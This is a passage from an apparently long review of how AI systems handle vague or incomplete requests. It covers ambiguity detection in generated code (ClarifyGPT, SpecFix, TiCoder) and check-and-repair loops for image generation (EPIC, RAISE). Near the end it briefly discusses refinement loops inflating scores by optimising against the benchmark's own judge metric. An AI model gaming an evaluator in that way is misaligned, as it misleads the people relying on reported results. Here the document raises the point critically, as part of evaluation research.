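where $f(r)$ is the average success rate over all the requirements. With 19 switches there are more than 500,000 combinations, and the optimiser could afford to test nine. It used the results so far to decide which combination to try next. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points, with prompts more than 40% shorter. It dropped 77% of the format requirements, compared with 53% of requirements overall, which makes sense given how often models handle format unprompted.

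The paper's headline figure of 4.8% is the average of the two gains, but most of it came from the two jobs other than the trip adviser. The trip adviser's gains were 0.8 and 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between prompts. Judging each candidate also costs more with COPRO-R. When the researchers gave plain COPRO the same budget of $5 per run on the code task, it finished only 0.2 points behind, although it took 2.8 times as long.

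Both optimisers also need a list of requirements to begin with, so neither could have added the visa reminder if nobody had thought of it. Developers usually discover such gaps by reading answers, and Yang and colleagues estimate how many they would have to read. Let $q$ be the chance that a given answer reveals the problem. This is the chance that the requirement applies, times the chance that the model violates it, times the chance that the reader notices. To find the problem with probability $s$, the developer must read

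$$N = \frac{\log(1-s)}{\log(1-q)}$$

answers. If a fifth of travellers are going abroad, the model forgets visas half the time and the developer always notices, then $q = 0.1$ and 95% confidence takes 29 answers. If the developer notices only half of the omissions, it takes 59. Even that may be optimistic, because an itinerary without a visa section looks perfectly complete to someone who isn't thinking about visas. Each model update can also change how often the model forgets, so the developer has to start reading again.

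*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) tries to help users remember what to include in a prompt. Its program generates guidelines for a given type of task, which users receive before they write. Following them improved performance by 15% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark. Users still have to supply the missing facts, and the paper concludes that the losses from underspecification "can hardly be reduced without user knowledge".

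## Programs written from ambiguous descriptions

A model could ask the user for missing facts if it could detect that something was missing. For computer programs, software can check for this by sampling several programs from one description, running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, the programs presumably reflect more than one reading of the description. However, the model can also misread the description the same way every time, and comparing outputs would not reveal that error.

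### The largest value in a mixed list

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises that researchers use to test language models. Task 294 asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes integers, decimals and text. Given [3, 4.5, "cat"], the function could return 4.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest integer. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number. These programs failed because the benchmark's hidden tests accept only the largest integer.

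Most people would probably read the description as the model did. A nearly identical exercise appears in w3resource's *Python*, part of a tutorial site. Its sample list contains only integers and text, and its solution checks for integers. Both readings give 5 for that list, so whoever wrote the solution may never have thought about decimals. If the MBPP task has a similar history, the intent behind its tests comes partly from how somebody happened to write the code. But a user who does want the largest integer still gets a program that runs, looks sensible and returns the wrong value for some lists.

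### Detecting ambiguity by resampling

Richter and Papadakis start from the set of programs that a description $d$ allows:

$$\mathbb{I}(d) = \{P_1, P_2, \dots\}$$

One member of this set is the intended program $P^*$. For task 294, the set contains at least one program that finds the largest number and one that finds the largest integer. The researchers run the programs a model writes on the same test inputs and cluster those whose outputs match on every input. Two programs with quite different code therefore count as one reading if they behave alike.

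Semantic collapse means that all the samples fall into one cluster even though the description allows several readings. It is benign if the cluster contains $P^*$ and detrimental if it doesn't. The samples alone can't show which kind has occurred, because they agree with each other in both cases.

The detection algorithm draws programs one at a time and compares each new program's outputs with those of the first program on the same inputs. It stops as soon as an output differs, since a single difference rules out collapse. If it reaches its limit of $k$ programs without finding a difference, it reports a collapse.

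The budget determines how much a run of matching programs is worth. The calculation is the same as for the number of itineraries that the trip adviser's developer has to read. If the model writes a program outside the cluster with probability $\epsilon$ or more, the chance of missing it is at most $\delta$ with a budget of

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is again 29. Ten matching programs, the number in the main experiment, only rule out alternatives that the model would write more than 26% of the time. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1% takes about 300 samples per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate this would cost over $391 for MBPP's 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task.

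Even 300 samples would show only which programs the model tends to write. If it never writes a largest-integer program, no amount of sampling will reveal that interpretation of the description.

### How often models collapse

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all of which now have successors. They used three benchmarks, each in its original form and in versions with deliberately damaged descriptions. MBPP had separate ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions.

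In ten samples, 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks produced indistinguishable programs, depending on the model and the type of damage. Disagreement did increase on average, so resampling has some basis, but even with 25 samples, 23.8% to 61.6% of tasks showed no disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest of these 25-sample rates on all three damaged versions, so there is little reason to expect better models to vary more.

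| Benchmark | Tasks | Detrimental collapse, original descriptions | Effect of damaging the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (beginner exercises) | 378 | 10% to 16% | Rises to between 23% and 55% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 164 | Just over 3% and up | Multiplied by 1.07 to 3.67 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 182 | 18% to 32% | Almost none |

The counts include more than misreadings. Richter and Papadakis record a detrimental collapse whenever all the samples behave alike and none passes the tests, which also happens if a model makes the same programming mistake in all ten. Such mistakes probably account for most of the LiveCodeBench figures, since the problems are hard and damaging their descriptions made almost no difference. The MBPP figures are better evidence of misreading because damaging the descriptions raised them sharply. But the researchers graded the programs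 against the original intent, some of which was missing from the damaged descriptions. The gaps and contradictions also did not arise in real work, so the rates for ordinary prompts could be quite different.

### Methods that rely on disagreement

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that programs sampled from a clear description behave alike and those sampled from an unclear one don't. Its system has a language model write some test inputs, then creates more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the sampled programs on all of these inputs. If the outputs differ, it takes one program from each group with matching outputs and has the model compare them and write questions about the differences. The system adds the user's answers to the description, and the model writes a final program.

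The comparison helps keep the questions relevant. For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether to sort in ascending or descending order. GPT-Engineer, a tool that questions the user about every request, asked five questions, including one about the programming language, although the prompt already contained Python code.

ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous. After ten participants answered its questions about them, GPT-4's success rate across all 427 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see the benchmark's tests, which were also used to grade the programs, so their answers may have been unusually helpful. But the gain was nearly as large, from 51.5% to 60.2%, with a stricter set of about 100 tests per task.

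Richter and Papadakis repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, replacing the user with a language model that knew the intended program. Success on the ambiguous version of MBPP rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% that the model achieved with the original descriptions. In 23.0% of tasks, the model wrote a wrong program without asking a question. Collapse explains these cases, which make up a little under half of the remaining failures. In another 25.7% of tasks, the program was wrong even though the model had asked at least one question, so badly aimed questions or plain errors must explain those failures. Questions can be badly aimed because they can only concern differences between the sampled programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks the user about empty lists.

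Resampling worked much better on HumanEval, where questions raised success from 71.4% to 82.9%, within 1.2 points of the original. Agreement between samples is a poor reason to go ahead without asking, but disagreement is a good reason to ask, even though it may come from a hard task rather than an ambiguous one.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. It runs the samples and returns a program from the largest cluster, which works if the right programs agree and the wrong ones fail in different ways. In a detrimental collapse, the vote is unanimous but wrong. Voting may also gain little on easy benchmarks. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) compared a majority vote of 20 programs with a single attempt for three models on HumanEval and MBPP, and the vote never scored two or more points higher.

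### Repairing the description

Jia and colleagues mainly present SpecFix, a system that rewrites an ambiguous description without asking anyone. Richter and Papadakis list it among the methods that collapse undermines. This is only partly fair, because SpecFix looks for disagreement but also uses any examples in the description.

One of Jia and colleagues' tasks was to delete repeating connections in a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping one copy of each. The description included an example that fitted only the first reading, yet all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. Because the programs matched, ClarifyGPT would not have asked a clarifying question. SpecFix ran the programs on the example, and all of them failed.

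If a cluster passes every example, SpecFix selects it, or the largest if several do. If none does, as here, SpecFix has the model repair a program until it passes. SpecFix then gives the model the selected program and the rejected ones, and asks for the smallest change to the description that would favour the selected one. In this case, the change was to add "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct programs every time.

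SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions and raised success on those by 15 percentage points on average. Over all tasks the gain was 3.6 points. The paper's headline figures give these as relative gains of 33.66% and 4.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. In Jia and colleagues' tests on HumanEval, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 0.9% in relative terms when SpecFix only reduced disagreement, by 4.2% when it only tried to match the examples, and by 6.8% when it did both.

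An example clarifies an ambiguous description only if the possible readings give different results for it. w3resource's sample list would not have shown which reading of task 294 was intended, because the largest number and the largest integer in the list are both 5.

### When vaguer descriptions give better code

SpecFix adds words to a description. In April 2026, Akli, Cordy and colleagues reported in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* that removing information sometimes helps too. They tested ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using three altered versions of each description. One replaced precise words with vaguer ones, another deleted a single constraint, and the third added typing and formatting errors.

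On HumanEval, deleting a constraint lowered success by 11.8 points on average, and vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1. On LiveCodeBench, the losses were 0.9 and 0.2 points. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. LiveCodeBench's competition problems give much of the same information in the prose, the list of constraints and the worked examples, so a model can use the others when one is incomplete or vague. HumanEval tasks are usually a few lines long, which leaves less room for repetition.

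The average change on LiveCodeBench was small because vaguer wording broke about 43 programs per model and fixed about 41. One of the problems describes roads between cities and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. The answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the longest path between two cities, because the traveller doesn't have to return to the start. Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 rather than the correct 11. When the researchers deleted the line limiting each road's length to $10^9$, the same model wrote a correct program.

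Akli and colleagues' explanation is that certain words and numbers lead a model to reproduce a memorised solution that doesn't fit the problem. Here they blame the length limit and a nearby warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store). In another problem, about exchanging currencies, replacing "currency" with "resource" led a model to work through the exchanges forwards, which was correct, instead of backwards. In both cases the full description was clear enough but the model carried it out badly, so if the explanation is right, removing the cue improved execution rather than interpretation.

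The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each model wrote one program per description at temperature 0, and almost any change to a prompt can change whether a borderline program is correct. Subtracting the other two versions from the paper's totals shows that typing and formatting errors fixed 296 programs and broke 338. Deleting constraints fixed 294. Typing errors are unlikely to remove many misleading cues, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

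The number of problems that improved in more than one model is close to what chance alone would produce, although this overlap is the researchers' best argument against chance. With vaguer wording, 69 of the 1,055 problems improved in at least two models, compared with about 58 expected if each model's improvements had been scattered at random. With a deleted constraint, 27 did, compared with about 31 expected. Akli and colleagues call the study exploratory and ask for controlled experiments. Their individual diagnoses may still be right, but a user cannot know beforehand which line to delete, and deleting one from short descriptions did clear harm.

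### Asking the user to confirm a test

A user who can't state a requirement in advance may still recognise a wrong result. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that relies on this ability. It has a language model write candidate programs and tests, runs every program on every test and shows the user one test at a time. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user might see a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the programs that keep the repeated 2.

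It chooses tests that split the remaining programs as evenly as possible. If $G_t^+$ is the set of programs that pass test $t$ and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, because either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

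Fakhoury and colleagues asked 15 programmers to find the one correct program among five suggestions. Programmers who saw only the list were right 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, this rose to 84%. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer. The researchers had picked tests that would eliminate at least one bad suggestion, which a live system can't guarantee.

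In a third version, participants filled in the expected output themselves and were right 64% of the time, which was not reliably better than with the plain list. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test "[1, 2, 4, 6] gives 0" accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, but some participants might also have accepted 3 if the test had given it as the answer.

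The researchers also ran TiCoder on whole benchmarks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On MBPP, GPT-4's success rate rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes-or-no question and to 83.7% after five. Putting all the benchmark's visible tests into the prompt instead gave 80.9%, about the same as asking one well-chosen question. For about 13% of the tasks, none of the 100 sampled programs was correct, so choosing among them could not have succeeded.

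Collapse is a problem here as well. If every candidate for task 294 returns the largest number, all of them return 4.5 for [3, 4.5, "cat"]. A test proposing 4.5 scores 0, as does every other test on which the candidates agree, so TiCoder's scoring does not favor the one that matters. If the user sees that test and rejects it, no program is left. The system's first description, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), allows the set of returned programs to be empty. An empty list is more useful than a wrong program because the user can see that something has gone wrong.

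### From tests to formal properties

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues for turning informal requests into a range of specifications that a computer can check, a task he calls intent formalisation. The simplest are tests, each of which covers a single input. Postconditions go further by stating properties that the output must have for any input, and the computer can check them each time the program runs. Richer logical properties let a verifier prove that a program is correct for all possible inputs. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and software can generate the program from them.

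Lahiri's main example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the request could mean [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. His postcondition for the second reading requires the result to contain every item that appears exactly once in the input and no others.

This correctly rejects [1, 2, 3, 4]. However, 1 appears only once in the input and nothing limits how often it appears in the result, so a function meant to remove duplicates could add one, return [1, 1, 3, 4], and still pass.

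Mistakes like this are why Lahiri considers checking specifications the central difficulty, since only the user knows what they should contain. He proposes two partial checks that need only a few trusted input-output pairs. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct outputs, and complete if it rejects altered versions of them. For example, changing the correct output [1, 3, 4] to [1, 1, 3, 4] would expose the gap in the postcondition. The method has caught errors that people missed. Expert reviewers rated GPT-4's specification for finding the shared elements of two lists as strong, but automated checking showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

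The results so far come mainly from benchmarks. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Some of those they caught had been missed by an established tool. A system called 3DGen has translated the official documents for 20 network data formats into a specialised language, and other software used the translations to generate provably correct programs for reading the data. Lahiri still relies on the 15-person TiCoder study for evidence that confirming specifications helps people. He lists seven open problems, including how to choose the few properties worth a user's attention and how to specify a change to existing software.

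A proof shows that a program matches its specification, so it can't correct a misreading that both share. If a model reads task 294 as asking for the largest number, it may well write a program that returns the largest number and a specification that requires this, and the proof will succeed. To catch the error, a user who wants the largest integer would have to read the specification and notice that it allows decimals.

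## Pictures with many requirements: one attempt against checking and repair

A prompt can be complete and unambiguous and still produce the wrong picture. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for three red cups to the left of four blue bowls. An image model may draw a single cup or put the cups on the wrong side. Such errors are easy to see, and software can find many of them, so a program could check each picture and repair it.

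### How words steer a picture

The attention mechanism in a diffusion model sets how strongly each word of the prompt affects each region of the unfinished picture, and researchers can plot these strengths as a map. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2026) found that words also affect things they don't name. In "a howling wolf", "howling" affected both the wolf's mouth and a moon that the prompt doesn't mention. Models learn these associations from their training pictures. The associations usually help, because someone who asks for a polar bear, for example, probably expects snow.

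The associations cause errors when a prompt asks for something unusual. For "a woman writing with a dart", the model draws a pen because "writing" affects the area around the woman's hand more strongly than "dart" does.

The order in which a picture forms makes this worse. Early steps set the layout and the large shapes, and later steps add detail but cannot revise the layout. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the first steps produced a night scene with a moon. The word "midday" stayed in the prompt throughout, but the later steps could not change the sky.

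They then replaced the wolf and bat in the prompt with a dog and a bird for the first steps only. This gave a daytime layout, and the dog and bird became a wolf and a bat after they switched back to the original prompt. The stand-ins had to have the right shape. A version that started without a flying animal produced a sitting wolf with bat wings.

Huberman and colleagues turned this into a general method, in which a language model writes up to three prompts and decides when to switch between them. To get a lion doing a handstand, for example, the image model spends four of its 50 steps on a man doing a handstand, two on a man in a lion costume and the rest on a lion. On 100 hard prompts that defy common sense, FLUX.1's average rating rose from 44.3 to 62.1 on a scale from 20 to 100. The method didn't change the image model, which supports the explanation about early layout. But it still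 failed on a white glove with six fingers, and the researchers say it can't fix things the model is bad at, such as exact quantities.

### How small error rates add up

Errors compound in pictures as they do in answers to long lists of instructions. If a model meets each of $n$ requirements with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n$$

If a model meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in about 35% of pictures ($0.9^{10}$). To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

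*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and several universities, can be used to compare this sum with real pictures. It contains 800 prompts written from templates, with 100 prompts for each number of atomic requirements, or atoms, from three to ten. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. For half of the benchmark, people marked which atoms each picture satisfied.

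| Image model | Atoms correct | Whole prompts correct | Whole prompts predicted by $p^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30.5% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 67.0% | 15.3% | 10.9% |

The last column averages $p^n$ over the eight prompt sizes, using each model's overall share of correct atoms as $p$. The predictions are within five percentage points of the human judgments, so compounding accounts for most of the difference between the first two columns. The assumption that atoms are independent is only approximate. Some atoms are much harder than others (Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but the right positions only 60%), which lowers the chance of getting everything right. Errors that cluster in the same pictures raise that chance, because more of the other pictures then have no errors.

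Hiring people to tick boxes is slow, so Kamath and colleagues also built an automatic score, Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, looks at the picture and answers one question per atom. If $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to the correct answer for atom $i$, the score for a picture is one of two averages:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

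The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many atoms are right. A single failure lowers the geometric mean (GM) much more, so the GM serves as the prompt-level score. If nine atoms score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the AM is 0.89 and the GM is 0.63.

Researchers often call the GM "prompt-level accuracy", which is misleading because it is not the share of pictures that meet every requirement. The picture in that example is wrong, yet it scores 63 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a GM of 44.6, although people found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. The GM is better for ranking pictures. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect picture, the correct one has the higher GM 94.5% of the time.

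### When the prompt withholds the answer

The prompts in GenEval 2 combine many simple requirements. *GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, has 801 prompts that are hard in other ways, such as requests for a maze with exactly three solutions or 23 dice that add up to 131. Its creators started with about 1,600 ideas, tried them on five leading image models and removed the tasks that the models handled well. The scores therefore show where image models fail, but not how often they fail on ordinary requests.

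A picture must first pass some easy questions, such as whether it contains many dice. For most of the hard questions, the software draws boxes or lines on the picture, and a program does the counting or measuring. On a sample of these questions, a vision-language model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time with the boxes and lines. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a picture passes every question, leaving out tasks where the software couldn't locate what it had to measure.

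| Strict score | All tasks | Hidden calculations | Text | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 38.1 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | 37.5 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 40.5 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 |

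Google's Nano Banana Pro did best of the image models on the original prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 overtook it once the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the prompts.

One task shows how rewriting can help so much. The prompt describes an amateur football ground with a results board showing that the Swifts and Otters drew 1–1 and the Otters beat the Badgers 2–0. By an odd club tradition, the captain of the bottom team celebrates and the top team's substitutes hold their heads in despair. The prompt gives each team's shirt colour but not the final table. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none, so the celebrating captain must wear the Badgers' purple.

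An image model tends to draw the winners celebrating. A language model can work out the table and put the answer in the prompt, so the image model only has to draw a man in purple with his arms up. This fits the scores, which improved most by far in tasks with hidden calculations. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built specifically to rewrite prompts, barely changed the total (15.1), presumably because it is worse at working out such answers.

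GenOlympiad had even tried to exclude such tasks by instructing the program that proposed ideas to avoid tasks whose answer a language model could compute and then describe in words.

Rewriting hurt the people who were copying a picture with DALL-E 3 because GPT-4 was not given the target picture and could not work out its details by reasoning. GenOlympiad is also less strict, since its questions cover only the constraints in the prompt and invented details usually don't affect the score. Rewriting is therefore useful when the missing details follow from the prompt, but risky when only the user knows them.

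Rewriting a prompt can also help when the prompt requires no reasoning. On GenEval 2, longer versions of the prompts raised the share of FLUX.1 pictures that people found fully correct from 15.3% to 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gained only about one percentage point. Here too, people checked the pictures against the original prompt, so harmless additions didn't lower the score.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score without using an image model. It wrote a web page whose code draws the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in the table twice, once rewriting prompts for an image model and once writing code, which helps to separate reasoning from drawing. Its results for hidden calculations and text were about the same both ways. Code did better on quantities (a loop that draws a sweet 37 times produces 37 sweets) and much better on spatial tasks, as one would expect if the image model were the weak point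 there. The comparison isn't perfect, because the coding models could also search the web. Their pictures were also less attractive, averaging 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

### Checking each requirement and repairing failures

Most people who want a picture of cups and bowls want it to look drawn or photographed, so they need an image model. EPIC, from the Korean university POSTECH, leaves the image model unchanged and adds a verification loop around it.

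**Compiling the prompt.** A language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, turns the prompt into a list of checks. The prompt about cups and bowls would produce five: exactly three cups, exactly four bowls, red cups, blue bowls, and cups to the left of the bowls. Ordinary code looks for faults, such as a check on an object missing from the list, and runs the language model again if it finds any. After that, the list stays fixed. The language model also writes up to eight rewordings of the prompt, and the image model draws its first picture from one of them.

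**Verifying the picture.** Separate tools handle different kinds of check:

- A detector called SAM 3 finds the cups. EPIC counts them twice, once with a high bar for confidence and once with a lower one. If both counts are three, the check passes. If three lies between the two counts, the result is "uncertain", and otherwise the check fails.
- Another model, SigLIP 2, compares a crop around each cup with the words "red cup". The lowest score decides, so a single blue cup can fail the check.
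- A formula compares the outlines of the cups and bowls to see which are further left. For "in front of" and "behind", EPIC also estimates depth.
- Qwen3-VL judges written text and has the final word on actions such as chasing, which the other tools handle badly.

EPIC normally accepts a picture only when every check passes, and it treats "uncertain" as a failure. Qwen3-VL can override repeated failures on some checks, such as colour, but not on checks of number or left-right position.

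**Editing or resampling.** If a check fails, fixed rules determine the next action. When one cup is missing and the picture already contains both kinds of object, an editing model adds a cup. When there are two cups too many, or the cups are on the wrong side, EPIC discards the picture and generates a new one from another rewording. This fits Huberman and colleagues' finding that a picture with the wrong layout is hard to fix afterwards. EPIC recolours objects only once their number is right, because generating a new picture would undo the recolouring.

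The loop ends when a picture passes or when EPIC has used 32 generations and edits. If no picture has passed by then, EPIC returns the best candidate, giving priority to correct counts.

The closest earlier system is *RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It also redraws, rewords and edits, but a language model revises its list of requirements as it runs, partly based on earlier pictures. Mun and colleagues point out that one wrong judgement can then change what the loop checks for in later rounds.

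Both systems were tested on GenEval 2 with the same small image model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, and a limit of 32 generations and edits. The test also included best-of-32, which generates 32 pictures and keeps the one that NVILA, a vision-language model, scores highest.

| Method | GM (prompt level) | AM (atom level) | Generations and edits per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 34.16 | 79.06 | 1 | 4 |
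| Best-of-32 | 41.60 | 82.38 | 32 | 153 |
| RAISE | 52.23 | 86.28 | 19.8 | 718 |
| EPIC | 71.46 | 90.25 | 13.6 | 176 |

EPIC more than doubled the prompt-level score of a single pass but took about 40 times as long. The exact figure may be slightly high by chance. In five further runs on 240 of the prompts, EPIC averaged 65.9 and RAISE 49.4, but EPIC scored higher in every run. EPIC also led with another image model, Qwen-Image.

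### Why 32 attempts gained so little

Best-of-32 gained only 7 points, far less than it would have with independent attempts and a perfect checker. Even if each picture had only a 35% chance of being right, 32 independent attempts would almost always include a success.

Choosing among many attempts evidently works for simple requests but not for complicated ones. With three atoms in the prompt, best-of-32 raised the GM from 63.2 to 75.7. With ten, the GM went from 17.2 to 16.5, so the 32 pictures were no better than one. On the original GenEval benchmark, where the prompts are short, best-of-32 reached 96.4%, compared with EPIC's 90.0%.

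There are two plausible reasons for this. First, the checker, NVILA, gives the whole picture a single score, and a picture with nine of ten details correct looks much like one with all ten. Second, the attempts aren't independent. They start from different noise, but the same words bring in the same associations every time, so 32 pictures of a woman writing with a dart may all show her holding a pen. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* that if a model can't handle all the details of a prompt in one pass, the chance of success stays near zero however many pictures it draws.

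Mun and colleagues also tested EPIC with editing switched off. This version can only draw new pictures and check them, which makes it a kind of best-of-n. It still scored 64.0 with an average of 19 pictures, so about 22 of the 30 points that separate EPIC from best-of-32 don't depend on repair. Those points must come mostly from the itemised checks and the varied wording, neither of which the best-of-32 method seems to have had.

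Removing the rewordings lowered EPIC's score by 11.8 points, more than removing any other part did, probably because a new description is more likely than fresh noise to produce a new layout. Nobody tested best-of-32 with EPIC's checks but a single wording, so it's unclear how much of the 22 points came from the checks and how much from the rewordings.

Repair also helps. Jaiswal and colleagues compared it with making extra attempts, and the same vision-language model chose the final picture in both cases. Their hardest prompts combined seven concepts, such as colours, shapes and styles. When Qwen-Image drew 16 pictures and the vision-language model chose one, the chosen picture met every requirement in 49.6% of cases. When Qwen-Image drew two pictures and used the rest of the 16 calls to correct them, this rose to 66.5%. For prompts with one concept, the gain was under 4 percentage points.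 A different, stronger model did the final grading. People also preferred the repaired pictures, by 58.7% to 41.3%.

An edit can also break something that was right before. In *Look Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a planning model that can go back to any earlier picture instead of always editing the latest one. With equal budgets, this approach scored 5.0 points higher on GenEval 2 than always editing the latest picture and 2.8 points higher than always editing the best one. Their full system reached a GM of 84.3.

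### How much of the gain is real

A loop can raise its score by finding pictures that the judge wrongly accepts. The risk is greatest when the loop's verifier and the benchmark's judge are related models, since they may make the same mistakes. GenEval 2 uses Qwen3-VL as its judge, and EPIC uses a model from the same family to write its checks and carry out some of them.

This probably explains little of EPIC's gain. EPIC runs Qwen3-VL on only 0.36 pictures per prompt, compared with 7.12 in RAISE, so RAISE should have benefited more. When Mun and colleagues used Qwen3-VL for all of EPIC's checking, the score fell to 63.7. That version stopped after about six generations and edits instead of 14, which suggests that Qwen3-VL accepted pictures too readily. The gains also don't fit this explanation, because accuracy on counts, which SAM 3 checks, rose from 57.6% to 85.0%, while accuracy on actions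 rose only from 37.6% to 41.6%.

Wang and colleagues' score of 84.3 deserves more suspicion, because their loop submits the picture with the highest Soft-TIFA geometric mean, which is the score the benchmark reports. The training reward also included that score. Optimizing hard for a score can raise it more than it improves the pictures. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 63.4 in a single pass, up from 44.6 for the first Nano Banana, so image models are also improving without a loop.

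EPIC's lead over RAISE comes entirely from counting, where it scored 85.0% to RAISE's 68.5%. RAISE was more accurate on objects, attributes, positions and actions. EPIC's advantage therefore matters less for prompts that don't ask for exact numbers. On a more natural set of 600 prompts from another benchmark, UniGenBench++, EPIC met every requirement in 64.5% of cases, compared with 61.2% for a single pass and 69.5% for RAISE. The differences in average accuracy between EPIC and the other methods on these prompts were not statistically significant.

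Twenty-five volunteers compared pictures for the 200 prompts of DrawBench, an older and more varied collection. They judged EPIC's picture closer to the prompt than the single-pass picture 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, which was again not a significant difference. Mun and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the GenEval 2 pictures, where the measured gain was largest.

Part of the problem is that the list of checks can be incomplete. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, the list covered the whole prompt for 97.6% of GenEval 2's template sentences but only 73.5% of DrawBench's prompts. The missing requirements mainly concerned pose, style, roles and overall composition. Because the list stays fixed, a requirement left out at the start is missing from every later round.

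Errors compound in the checks as well as in the pictures. The audit found that EPIC was right 91.7% of the time when it judged a requirement met, but it recognised only 61.8% of the requirements that pictures met. If those misses were independent, a flawless picture of the cups and bowls would pass all five checks only 9% of the time ($0.618^5$). The true figure is probably higher, since misses tend to cluster in pictures that are hard to read. EPIC must still be rejecting many good pictures, which wastes time but does less damage than accepting bad ones.

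Even perfect checks would cover only what is written in the prompt. EPIC's language model is told to keep every explicit detail when it rewords a prompt, and to vary the style, framing, mood or scene between versions. That variety helps the image model produce a layout with the right number of cups. But someone who pictured the cups and bowls as a soft watercolour, and didn't think to say so, could get a gloomy photograph that passes all five checks. EPIC would stop and return it, even with most of its budget left.

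## The proposal to replace one generation with a planned production process

Liu and colleagues, who named the intent-execution gap, want a system that also works out what the user left vague, which EPIC doesn't attempt. Their main example is video, where few people get what they want from one generation.

The proposal describes how someone makes a short drama with current tools. The creator draws up a storyboard, generates a still picture (a keyframe) for each shot, and rewords prompts until a video model produces an acceptable clip of 5 or 10 seconds. The creator discards clips that fail because the colours shift from one clip to the next, a character's face changes, or the lips don't match the words, then edits the rest together by hand, adds sound and increases the resolution. The creator does all the planning and checking, and much of the computing goes into clips that nobody uses.

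### From "suspense" to camera instructions

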